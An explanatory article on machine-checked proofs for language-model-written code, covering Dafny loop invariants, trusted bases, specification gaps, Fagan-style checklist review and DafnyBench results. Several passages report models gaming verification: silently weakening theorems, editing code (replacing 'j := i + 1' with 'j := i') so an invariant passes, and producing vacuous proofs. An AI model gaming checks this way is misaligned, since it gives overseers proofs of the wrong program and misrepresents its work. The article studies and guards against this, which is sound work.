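# Machine-checked proofs for code written by language models, and whether they can replace checklist review

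## How a program is proved correct, and how a checklist review works

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise specification on every possible input, not only the inputs someone tested. A computer checks the proof. Deductive verification, which involves annotating a program's text and reasoning about it statement by statement, dates from work by Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969, according to the compiler researcher Xavier Leroy. For most of the time since, specialists wrote the proofs by hand, and few programs had one. Language models now write proofs, often together with the code. Because a separate program checks each proof, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it, but someone still has to judge whether the model proved the right specification.

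Developers of safety-critical software have long relied on a different safeguard, the checklist review, in which people (and lately language models) inspect code against a fixed list of questions. Proofs and reviews are both meant to keep faults out of the finished program, but they cover partly different things, so a proof can replace a review only where the two overlap.

### A small proof, step by step

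Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, use a textbook example: a method that returns the largest number in an array. It is in Dafny, a programming language that comes with a verifier, a tool that tries to prove automatically that code meets its specification. With the variables renamed and the loop slightly simplified, the method looks like this:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (best: int)
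  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] <= best
  ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == best
{
  best := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] <= best
    invariant exists j :: 0 <= j < i && a[j] == best
  {
    if a[i] > best { best := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The line that begins with "requires" is the precondition, which must hold before the method runs. Here the caller must supply at least one number, because an empty array has no largest element. The "ensures" lines are postconditions, which must hold afterwards: no element exceeds `best`, and `best` occurs somewhere in the array. Both postconditions are needed, because with the first alone, code that returned a number larger than every element would pass. The precondition and postconditions together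 make up the specification, also called the method's contract.

The loop is the hard part because it may run twice or a million times, and a proof cannot follow each pass separately. The proof instead uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here, the invariant is that `best` is the largest of the first `i` elements. On the array 3, 7, 5, the pair (`i`, `best`) starts at (1, 3), becomes (2, 7) and ends at (3, 7), and the invariant is true each time. To cover all arrays, the verifier has to prove three things about the invariant.

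The invariant must hold when execution reaches the loop. At that point `i` is 1 and `best` is `a[0]`, which is the largest of the first `i` elements because it is the only one. The precondition guarantees that this element exists.

Each pass through the loop must preserve the invariant. Suppose `best` is the largest of the first `i` elements when a pass begins. If `a[i]` is greater than `best`, the code copies it into `best`, which is then larger than all the earlier elements. Otherwise `best` is already at least as large as `a[i]` and stays the same. Either way, `best` is now the largest of the first `i + 1` elements. The code then raises `i` by one, so the invariant is true again.

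Finally, the invariant and the loop's exit condition must together imply the postconditions. The loop stops when `i` is no longer less than the array's length. The invariant guarantees that `i` never exceeds that length, so `i` must equal it, and the largest of the first `i` elements is therefore the largest element of the array.

This is ordinary mathematical induction on the number of passes. Invariants can be true but too weak to prove the result. Without the "exists" line, the remaining lines hold at the start and after every pass, but they don't show that `best` is actually in the array when the loop exits. Dafny also requires a proof that the loop ends, based on a quantity that decreases on every pass and cannot decrease forever. Here that quantity is the array's length minus `i`. Sun and colleagues write it out, although Dafny can infer it for a loop this simple.

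### From annotations to formulas

Contracts, invariants and any other formal text that a programmer adds for the verifier go by the name of annotations. The verifier combines them with the code to produce verification conditions, which are purely logical formulas. The main trick is Hoare's rule for assignment: for a statement to be true after `x := e`, the same statement with `e` written in place of `x` must be true before. Applying the rule backwards through the loop removes the program text. Write *n* for the length of the array, *b* for the value of `best` and *I*(*i*, *b*) for the whole invariant, and what remains is:

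```
start:              n > 0                        implies  I(1, a[0])
pass, new maximum:  I(i, b) and i < n, a[i] > b   implies  I(i+1, a[i])
pass, no change:    I(i, b) and i < n, a[i] <= b  implies  I(i+1, b)
exit:               I(i, b) and i >= n            implies  the postconditions
```

Dafny passes such formulas to Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The theories are those of numbers, arrays and similar data. Z3 searches for values that would make a formula false. If it can show that there are none, the condition holds. It may also find such values, or run out of time without an answer.

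A rejection is therefore less informative than an acceptance. A June 2025 post on the Dafny project's blog gives a method that computes the integer square root of *N* by raising *r* from zero for as long as (*r*+1)² ≤ *N*. The code and specification are both correct, but Dafny rejects the method until the programmer adds an annotation, the invariant *r*² ≤ *N*. When a proof fails, the programmer cannot tell at once whether the code is wrong, the specification is wrong or an annotation is missing. Finding the missing annotation takes knowledge of logic that most developers lack, and it was one of the first verification tasks that researchers gave to language models.

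With a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), a person writes the proof, or a script of commands that builds it, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The person has to supply the argument, though automation helps with routine steps, but the method is not limited to the kinds of formula a solver can handle. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on verified compilers, traces proof assistants back to Automath in 1967, followed by Coq and Isabelle in the 1980s. Automatic provers developed in parallel from 1960. Neither approach could produce a machine that settles every mathematical question, because Church and Turing had shown in the 1930s that no such procedure exists.

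### What a proof can claim

The proof in the array example shows that code meets a functional specification, a formal account of the results it must give. The best-known case at full scale is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has complete control of the hardware, so any bug in it can do arbitrary damage. The developers' journal paper, *seL4*, reports a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code always follows an abstract specification of its behaviour, assuming that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware are correct. The specification leaves some choices open. For instance, it lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, while the C code picks by priority. The developers are careful about calling the kernel "secure", because their model may be too coarse for the proof of functional correctness to settle whether information leaks through covert channels.

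A much weaker claim is that a program never crashes, meaning that it never divides by zero, reads outside an array or follows a null pointer. Nobody has to write a specification for this, because almost every program should satisfy it, but testing usually cannot establish it. The seL4 paper gives an example in C, a single statement that sets `z` to `x/y` if `x` is less than `y` and to `y/x` otherwise. Two tests, with (x, y) set to (4, 2) and (8, 16), execute every line and take both branches, yet the statement divides by zero on (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Proving that a program never crashes does not show that its answers are correct. A version of `Largest` that always returned `a[0]` would never crash on a non-empty array, even though `a[0]` may not be the largest element. A functional proof normally includes a proof that the program never crashes. Dafny will not accept the array method until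 it has shown that `a[i]` lies inside the array, and the seL4 proof rules out buffer overflows, null-pointer accesses and kernel calls that never return.

The remaining claim is that one program behaves like another. An equivalence proof shows that two programs give the same results on every permitted input, so the old program serves as the specification. This suits a team rewriting working code to make it faster or to move it to another language, because they don't have to state formally what the code should do. However, the new program also keeps every fault in the original. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof in Coq of this kind of claim. The proof shows that the machine code CompCert produces behaves as the source program prescribes, including any errors in the source.

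### Checklist review

The modern checklist review descends from the inspections that Michael Fagan developed at IBM. Fagan began in hardware, where an error in silicon meant scrapping the pieces, fixing the design and manufacturing the batch again. In a later memoir, Fagan traces a concern with the cost of rework to that experience. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) set out the procedure for software. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977) extended it beyond systems programming and advised each installation to adapt the checklists to its own work.

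Fagan's team has four members: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. After a briefing, each member studies the material alone, using a checklist of clues to common errors. At the meeting, one of them, usually the coder, paraphrases the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once, while the others look for errors without trying to solve them. After the meeting, the author fixes the errors and the moderator confirms that every issue is resolved. If the fixes changed more than five percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again. For systems code, Fagan planned on about 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting, with no session longer than two hours.

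NASA adopted a closely related process. Its standard for formal inspections, NASA (2013), calls for at least three inspectors and lists four roles: author, moderator, reader and recorder. The author may not be the reader, because authors tend to read what they meant rather than what they wrote. NASA's *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists* recommends peer reviews or inspections for all safety-related software components, and tells the moderator to choose checklist items that fit the qualities the team cares about most.

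The questions themselves are a mixed lot. Some are close to what a compiler checks anyway. Rose-Hulman's *Code Inspection Checklist* (2007), a short teaching handout, has several of these, with a note that a real list would be much longer and would grow out of the organisation's own past errors. Others concern the requirements and not the code, like many of those in NASA's *Instructional Handbook for Formal Inspections* (2013). A few typical questions, in paraphrase, show how unevenly a proof covers them:

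| Question for the reviewer | From | What a Dafny proof does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does every variable get a value before use? | Rose-Hulman | Settles it |
| Can any loop run for ever? | Rose-Hulman | Settles it, if Dafny proves termination |
| Does each test use the right variable? | Fagan | Exposes the error, if it breaks the specification |
| Does the commonest case come first in the branch? | Fagan | Nothing; this concerns speed |
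| Does each variable have a comment describing it? | Rose-Hulman | Nothing |
| Are the requirements open to misreading? | NASA | Nothing; a person had to settle this to write the specification |
| Are the listed functions enough for the mission? | NASA | Nothing |

Fagan's sample error list, the main record of a code inspection, has the same mixture. Each entry gives a line number, a type, a severity, and whether something is missing, wrong or superfluous. In one, the inspectors report that the program performs a name check one time too few, which is the kind of error that breaks a loop invariant. In another, they object that the design should allow for a full stop in a last name. A proof that the code matched the design would still have succeeded, because the fault was in the design.

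The error list is used to produce a tally by module and a summary for managers, with the hours spent. NASA's handbook adds optional forms for open issues, each with a named person responsible for closing it, and for errors found in the years after delivery. The forms include a space to speculate about why nobody found an error sooner. A review therefore leaves evidence of who looked, for how long, and what they found and fixed, but unlike a proof, it leaves nothing that a second party could run again to get the same verdict. Studies differ a good deal on how many faults such reviews catch.

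### What proofs cost before language models

Few programs had such proofs, mostly because of the labour involved. Klein (2009) reports that the seL4 kernel itself took the team 2.2 person-years, including a prototype in Haskell, while the proof took about 20. Some 9 of those 20 went into tools, libraries and other groundwork that later projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof specific to this kernel. The proof needed 200,000 lines of Isabelle script for 7,500 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project, estimates that this would make a stack of paper about half a metre high.

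At Fagan's rates, four people reviewing all 8,700 lines of C in the kernel would each need about 70 hours of preparation and 58 hours of meetings. That is roughly 510 person-hours in total, or less than a third of a person-year, before any repairs. The seL4-specific proof took roughly forty times as much effort. This comparison is crude, because the rates come from IBM systems code of the 1970s and the two activities do not provide the same assurance, but it gives the order of magnitude. Klein expected a second kernel of the same kind to need only 6 person-years of proof.

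Most of that labour went into invariants. In the larger of the two stages of the seL4 proof, which took 8 person-years, they accounted for 80 percent of the effort. They also made changes harder, because a new feature has to preserve every existing invariant. Adding a simple system call took a day of programming and less than a week of proof. But one optimisation that touched under five percent of the code broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and the team spent about a person-year redoing proofs.

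CompCert took less work, but still more than an ordinary project could manage. The first published version had 42,000 lines of Coq and took about three person-years. By 2018 it had grown to around 100,000 lines and six person-years, according to *Formal Verification of Compilers*, a set of lecture slides from Portland State University. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to the Dafny blog.

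Language models can reduce the labour of writing such proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes how Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, proved one stage of another verified compiler correct. The model produced about 7,800 lines of Rocq in roughly 96 hours, while a comparable proof had once taken the essay's author several months. The author wrote none of the proof code, but explained the reasoning whenever the model got stuck and had already published the technique it adapted. The model therefore saved labour on an argument whose outline an expert already had. The essay also warns that models sometimes weaken a theorem, without saying so, to make it easier to prove. The proof checker will accept the weaker theorem, so someone has to read the statement to notice the change.

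## What a checked proof guarantees in theory

The basic argument for using unreliable language models as provers is that a sound proof checker rejects any invalid proof. Finding a proof takes ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical because each step either follows from the rules or does not. Computer scientist Martin Kleppmann concludes in *Prediction* (2025) that a model's hallucinations do not matter here, because the model has to try again whenever the checker rejects a proof. Mistakes therefore use time and computing power but don't make a false theorem pass, though a model can still get a weakened theorem past the checker.

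If one proof attempt in fifty is valid, the chance of at least one valid proof in 200 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent, and the failed attempts do no harm. With a fallible check, repetition raises the chance of accepting a wrong program. If a reviewer passes one wrong program in a hundred and a model submits 200 wrong programs, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

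The argument has four premises: the checker accepts only valid proofs, the checker is practical to run, the formal model matches the program that runs, and the theorem expresses what people wanted.

### Soundness and the cost of checking

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false statement. The argument doesn't need the checker to be complete, which would mean accepting every true statement. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks every proof. As Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026), users can also export a proof and run it through independently written checkers, in the hope that no two share the same bug.

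During 2026, AI tools became good at finding bugs in these checkers, including Lean's own kernel. In response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, which Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, has a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. Assuming that set theory is consistent, the proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm. Faults in the compiler or runtime could still matter, so the team also made a version in Rust. This doesn't provide absolute certainty, but several different programs would now have to accept a false theorem for it to get through. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a checker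 bug without being asked to.

Dafny has no comparable kernel. Its verifier calculates the weakest precondition of each method body, the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees the postcondition. It then checks whether the method's stated precondition implies this condition. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) proves that this procedure is sound for a subset of Dafny with recursion, loops and arrays. If the implication holds for every method, every method meets its contract whenever it starts in a state that satisfies its precondition. The full Dafny verifier has no such proof, and earlier work found soundness bugs in it.

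Checking can also take a lot of memory and time. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, describes how one mathematician ran out of memory while compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof compiled on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura warns that rechecking with external kernels does not yet scale to proofs of this size. In Dafny, the annotations are only hints, so the solver has to search for the rest of the argument, and the search can time out.

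### Termination

Partial correctness means that if a program finishes, its result meets the specification. Total correctness also requires the program to finish. The difference matters because a program that loops forever is partially correct for any specification. Dafny verifies total correctness, according to *A Tutorial on Using Dafny to Construct Verified Software* (2017).

For the array method, termination was obvious. It is harder to prove for John McCarthy's "91 function", which Nezamabadi and colleagues use as a test case:

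```
method M(n: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r == if n <= 100 then 91 else n - 10
  decreases 111 - n
{
  if n > 100 { return n - 10; }
  var tmp := M(n + 11);
  r := M(tmp);
}
```

The "decreases" line names a measure, a quantity that must shrink at every recursive call without starting below zero. The call on `n + 11` shrinks it. For the call on `tmp`, the verifier must prove that `tmp` is greater than `n`, which follows from the function's postcondition. By that postcondition, `tmp` is 91 if `n` is at most 89, and `n + 1` if `n` is between 90 and 100, so it is greater than `n` in both cases. The verifier can assume the postcondition here without circularity because the call that produced `tmp` had a smaller measure, so the postcondition holds for that call by induction.

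Many proofs about large systems do not show that the code terminates. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) proves that a small JavaScript engine never crashes on any input, but it counts a run that loops forever as safe. An engine that did nothing useful would also satisfy the theorem, so Ebner uses benchmarks to show that this one does useful work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves which outputs a small operating system may produce, but not that it ever produces any. A brake controller that froze could satisfy a theorem of this kind, so a reviewer has to check whether the proof covers termination.

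### Why a failed proof is ambiguous

No verifier can decide, for every program and specification, whether the program meets the specification. No verifier can even decide whether every program halts, because someone could write a program that runs the verifier on its own text and does the opposite of the verdict, looping if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if it is "loops", so the verdict would be wrong. A verifier that could always decide correctness could also decide whether any program *P* halts, by checking "run *P*, then return 0" against the specification "returns 0". Every sound verifier must therefore reject some correct programs or run forever on them.

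In practice, problems usually arise much earlier, with loops. Nezamabadi and colleagues give a method that adds the numbers from 1 to *n*, with two invariants: `i` stays between 1 and `n + 1`, and `sum` equals (`i` − 1) × `i` / 2. The verifier checks the postcondition for every value of `i` and `sum` that satisfies the invariants after the loop ends. Without the invariant about `sum`, the verifier must allow `i` = 4 and `sum` = 1000 for *n* = 3, although no run of the program reaches that state, so the proof fails even though the code is correct.

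The proof would also fail if the code had a bug, such as starting `i` at 2. It might fail even with correct code and sufficient annotations, because the solver must check formulas that multiply unknown whole numbers. No algorithm can decide all such formulas, so the solver relies on heuristics and a time limit.

A test can sometimes resolve the ambiguity, since a single wrong output proves that the code and specification disagree. If adding an annotation makes the proof succeed, the code already met the specification. Without either result, the failed proof is little evidence either way. This is a problem when a model makes the repairs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a model rewarded for finishing the proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem when it should be looking for the bug.

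### The trusted base

A proof also holds for the running program only if everything between the theorem and that program is correct. The set of things that must be correct is called the trusted base.

Dafny translates an annotated program into Boogie, an intermediate language made for verification, and the Boogie tool produces the formulas for the SMT solver. Separately, a compiler translates the program into a language such as C#, whose own tools produce the executable. If the verifier and the compiler interpret a statement differently, the proof is about a different program from the one that runs. *Baking for Dafny* (2025) notes that testing has uncovered several compiler bugs.

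The alternative is to prove the theorem about the bytes of the executable, which requires a mathematical model of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich use a model of RISC-V, an open processor design, written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. They add their own models of memory, devices and power failures. Ebner's proof is about an ordinary Linux program, so it needs a model of twelve system calls instead of devices.

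| Layer | Dafny program | Proof about the executable |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Trusted | Trusted |
| Meaning of the source language | Trusted | Not needed |
| Dafny's translation and Boogie | Trusted | Not needed |
| SMT solver | Trusted | Not needed, or a separate program checks its results |
| Kernel of the proof assistant | Not used | Trusted |
| Compiler, assembler and linker | Trusted | Not needed |
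| Libraries inside the executable | Trusted | Covered by the proof |
| Import of the executable into the proof assistant | Not used | Trusted |
| Processor and memory | Trusted | Trusted to match a formal model |
| Operating system and devices | Trusted | Trusted to match a formal model, unless the proof covers them |

This route leaves much less for people to inspect. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, but their theorem that the file system stays consistent depends on only about 4,000 lines of their own definitions and 21,000 lines of the Sail model. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof for the messaging protocol Signal, which depend on about 26,000 trusted lines. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers compiled code from 123 open-source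 libraries.

The models can be wrong too. Ebner had to fix the tool that translates Sail into Lean because it left out a pair of parentheses, which made every floating-point register eight bits wide. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the RISC-V model itself. They test their model against other implementations, but say such tests cannot cover every case. A model can also be too narrow. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that assumes one specific processor and a Linux kernel that never refuses certain requests for memory.

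A verified compiler removes the need to trust the translation, but *CompCert4Lean* (2026), a port of CompCert to Lean, still relies on formal accounts of the source and target languages, assumptions about external calls, and unverified parts from the preprocessor to the linker. Researchers have also worked on Dafny's own layers. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator* (2021) describes a version of Boogie that, on each run, produces a checkable certificate that its formulas imply the program's correctness. Nezamabadi and colleagues carried the guarantee for the 91 function through a verified compiler, but they had to prove the formulas by hand, which they say does not scale.

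A proof's link to the real program is weakest when a language model reads the code and writes its own formal version of it. Tolmach and Klaus cite a model-written formal version of ZooKeeper, a coordination service for distributed systems. That version kept old votes in a set, while the real code overwrote them, so a proof about it would not apply to ZooKeeper.

### The specification gap

Even with a perfect trusted base, the specification may be wrong. The specification gap is the difference between what a specification requires and what people wanted the program to do. Fagan's inspectors found one when they objected that a design did not allow for a full stop in a last name.

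A proof alone can't show that a specification matches what people want, because a proof connects one formal statement to another, and what people want isn't a formal statement. A team can write a second, more abstract specification and prove that the detailed one satisfies it. This may expose mistakes, but someone still has to compare the abstract specification with what people want.

Proof attempts catch some errors in specifications. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake makes the statement too strong, so every attempt to prove it will fail. If a mistake makes a statement too weak, a proof can succeed anyway. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that had to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The model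 declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Such a proof is called vacuous: the checker accepts it, although the statement specifies little or none of the intended behaviour. Audits have since measured how often vacuous proofs occur.

A successful proof can be evidence that its specification is correct, if the theorem is demanding enough. Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post argues that the best evidence for them is that the proof succeeded. A wrong definition would probably have made such an exact theorem false. A proof that a program never crashes is much weaker evidence for its specification, because many different programs satisfy that theorem.

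Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the gap also limits automatic translation from ordinary language into formal language. Their result is that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical texts is harder than the halting problem. This applies to a method that would work on all texts, and doesn't rule out settling what one particular requirement means. People usually do that by asking whoever wrote it, because the answer may not be in the text.

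### Kleppmann's forecast and the first reply

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. For most systems, Kleppmann argued, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, and users bear much of the cost of bugs. Proofs like seL4's took years of labour, and Kleppmann guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write them. Language models would make proofs far cheaper and also increase the need for them, because Kleppmann would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it. Kleppmann expected that developers with a specification and a checked proof would no longer need to read the code, just as they do not read the machine code that a compiler produces.

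Kleppmann conceded that writing the specification would become the hard part, but thought it was much easier than writing a proof by hand. He thought models could help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and that the risk of losing subtleties in translation seemed manageable.

*The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (2025), a blog post published four days later, agrees that proofs are getting easier to produce but is less confident about this last step. It argues that reviewing a model-written specification is useless unless the reviewer knows the formal system well enough to find holes in the specification, and very few people do. On this view, experts would still be scarce, but they would be needed to review specifications rather than to write proofs. Even an expert in logic cannot tell from the code whether an infusion pump should stop or continue when a sensor fails.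 That is a medical decision, and someone has to make it before the pump's response can be proved correct.

Experience since then supports both sides. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, formalising a cryptography paper took people one to two times as long as writing it, rather than the more usual ten. Most of their work went into the statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. That work was still much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand.

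In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles judged that by November 2026 AI had made formal verification mainstream, and that the volume of proofs had created a new problem. When a proof took years, readers could assume that its authors had chosen a meaningful theorem, because their reputations depended on it and other experts examined the work. Proofs that take little effort don't give readers that assurance. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they proved and what they had to trust.

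## Experiments on annotating existing Dafny programs

Annotating existing code is one of the simplest verification jobs for a language model. The model receives a program with its contracts and has to add any loop invariants, assertions and lemmas that Dafny needs to accept it. An assertion tells Dafny to prove a fact at one point in the code, so that later steps can use it. A lemma is a small theorem with its own proof, and the program can call it wherever it needs the result.

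Dafny proves every annotation before relying on it, so reviewers don't need to read the ones the model adds. They still need to read the contracts, but those existed before the model started work. This holds only if the model leaves the code and contracts unchanged, which it doesn't always do.

### The repair loop

Most of the experiments use the same loop. A script sends the model the unannotated program and asks for the missing annotations. The model returns the whole file with annotations added, which is easier than listing them separately when a program has several loops or nested loops. The script then runs Dafny on the file. If Dafny accepts it and it passes some checks against cheating, the task is complete. Otherwise the script sends back Dafny's error messages, which give the location and type of each failed proof, and the model tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, often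 ten, the task counts as a failure.

*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example of an invariant that fails. The loop below is from that example, with the variables renamed and the swap shortened. It moves array elements no larger than `limit` towards the front. When execution reaches the loop, `i` can be any position from 0 to `n`.

```
j := i + 1;
while j < n
{
  if A[j] <= limit {
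    A[i], A[j] := A[j], A[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
  j := j + 1;
}
```

A model proposed the invariant `i <= j <= n`. This looks right, because the loop only runs while `j` is less than `n`. But if `i` equals `n` at the start, `j` is `n + 1` and the invariant is false. The loop body never runs in that case, but the invariant still has to hold when execution reaches the loop. The reference solution allows for this:

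```
invariant 0 <= i < j <= n + 1
invariant j == n + 1 ==> i == n
```

Both lines hold when the loop starts, because `j` is one more than `i` and `i` is at most `n`. They also hold after each pass. A pass begins only if `j` is less than `n`, so `j` is at most `n` afterwards, and `i` stays below `j` because `i` never rises by more than one per pass.

An error message that the invariant fails on entry should lead a model to this repair. The model in the example instead changed the code, replacing `j := i + 1` with `j := i`, which made its invariant true. Any proof obtained this way applies to the changed program rather than the original.

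### A benchmark of 782 programs

Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) created *DafnyBench*, which became the standard test of this task. They collected about 15,000 public Dafny files from GitHub, all published before the end of 2023, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 5,000. They dropped files that Dafny did not accept, files without postconditions and files without any annotations to remove, which left 556. They added 62 textbook programs from the Clover project and 164 that other researchers had translated from Python exercises, for a total of 782.

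Each task is one of these programs with its invariants and assertions deleted and nothing marking where they were. A model succeeds if Dafny accepts the completed file, all the original preconditions and postconditions remain, and the file doesn't contain either of two commands that switch off checking. Each model gets ten attempts, with Dafny's error message after each failure.

In June 2024 the best model, Claude 3 Opus, solved 67.8 percent of the tasks. GPT-4 Turbo solved 59.8 percent, and CodeLlama, a small open model, solved 28.0 percent. These scores overstate the models' ability, because Dafny accepts 26.9 percent of the programs with no annotations. CodeLlama's score is only 1.1 percentage points above that baseline. If Claude 3 Opus solved all the tasks that needed no annotations, it solved about 56 percent of the rest.

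The best models solved about 54 percent of tasks on the first attempt and levelled off near 65 percent after five. Loughridge and colleagues suggest that either the models used the error messages poorly or the task was too hard for them. Success rates also fell as programs grew longer and needed more annotation.

Most of the programs are small. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median task is 31 lines long, with two loop invariants in its original proof, and that Dafny could prove about two thirds of the deleted annotations from the code and contracts alone. The benchmark takes every contract as given, so a high score shows that a model can complete proofs, but not whether the contracts are good.

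### Fixing the code and guiding the proof

DafnyPro adds three components to the repair loop. The first rejects any attempt that changes the original program. It uses Dafny's parser to strip the annotations from the model's file, then checks that the remaining code is identical to the original. Earlier evaluations checked for particular tricks and could miss a change like `j := i`.

Another component of DafnyPro removes invariants that the proof doesn't need. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, a loop searches an array for the first element above a threshold. If it finds none, the code sets `p` to the last position after the loop ends. The model wrote enough invariants to prove the postconditions, but it also added a false one, that `p` already has its final value when the loop counter reaches the end of the array. At that point `p` is still zero. An ordinary repair loop could spend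 several attempts trying to fix this line. DafnyPro deletes the invariants that Dafny cannot establish and runs the verifier again, repeating this until the proof succeeds or the postcondition fails. If the postcondition fails, DafnyPro restores the deleted lines, because one of them may be necessary and only need correcting. Deleting an invariant can't cause Dafny to accept a bad proof, since Dafny still has to prove everything from what is left.

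The third component is a list of eight general proof strategies, from which the model picks those that suit its failed attempts. One deals with a peculiarity of Dafny. Suppose an invariant counts how often a value occurs in `a[..i]`, the first `i` elements of an array, while the postcondition is about `a[..]`, the whole array. When the loop ends, `i` equals the array's length, so the two are the same, but Dafny may not make the connection. One extra line after the loop completes the proof:

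```
assert a[..] == a[..a.Length];
```

Another strategy is to use conditional invariants for boundary cases, which the loop with `i` and `j` needed. An expert wrote the eight strategies, but Banerjee and colleagues also showed that a model could derive one by comparing a failed attempt with a correct solution.

With DafnyPro and ten attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 86.2 percent of DafnyBench, about 16 percentage points more than without DafnyPro. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well, at 85.7 percent. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strategies contributed 10.0 points of the gain and the pruning 3.2. Another 3.6 points came from repairing the benchmark, not from better proofs. The script originally used to delete the annotations had left behind fragments of invariants that spanned several lines, so 70 of the 782 tasks did not compile.

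### Whether the scores are comparable

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reran DafnyBench on newer models in September 2025, keeping the original prompts and scoring but allowing longer outputs. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, solved 89.2 percent of the programs. The paper also reports 96 percent, the highest figure in circulation for DafnyBench, which is the share of programs that at least one of seven models solved. Four of the seven models tried only part of the benchmark.

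The combined figure is meaningful in practice because a team could run seven models and keep any proof that Dafny accepts. But that could take 70 attempts per program, so the figure is not directly comparable to scores for one model with ten attempts.

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.7 percent, or 725 of the 782 programs, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in a repair loop that keeps notes on earlier attempts. The paper reports a 6.5-point lead over the best earlier result, which it takes to be DafnyPro's 86.2 percent. It omits the 89.2 percent that Claude Opus 4.1 reached nine months earlier with a plain repair loop. The lead over that score is 3.5 points, and AxDafny allowed up to 20 attempts where the earlier loop allowed ten.

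In October 2026, Ma and colleagues reported 95.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 90.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their version of the task removes more, including lemma calls and the measures that prove termination. They tested the models on a subset of the programs that they had not used to train their own model.

| Date | Source | Best result | Attempts | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
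| June 2024 | Loughridge and colleagues | 67.8% (Claude 3 Opus) | 10 | Preconditions and postconditions |
| September 2025 | Bursuc and colleagues | 89.2% (Claude Opus 4.1); 96.8% (seven models combined) | 10 per model | Preconditions and postconditions |
| January 2026 | Banerjee and colleagues | 86.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 10 | Everything except annotations |
| June 2026 | Breen and colleagues | 92.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Up to 20 | Original contract clauses; a second model looks for other cheating |
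| October 2026 | Ma and colleagues | 95.4% (Claude Opus 4.7), on a subset | Up to 20 turns | The full specification, with nothing added |

These experiments all test versions of one task, but their rules differ enough to make gaps of a few points between them meaningless. The original rule lets a model change the executable code as long as it keeps the contracts, and Banerjee and colleagues argue that this inflated earlier scores. Scores also depend on whether a model may write new lemmas. GPT-5.5's score rose from 88.9 to 92.0 percent when Breen and colleagues allowed it to do so.

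Loose scoring cannot explain most of the rise since 2024, though, because the highest score for a single model comes from the test with the strictest check on contracts. Some of the rise could be due to models having seen the answers in training. The original annotated programs were on GitHub before 2024, and Loughridge and colleagues warned of this possibility.

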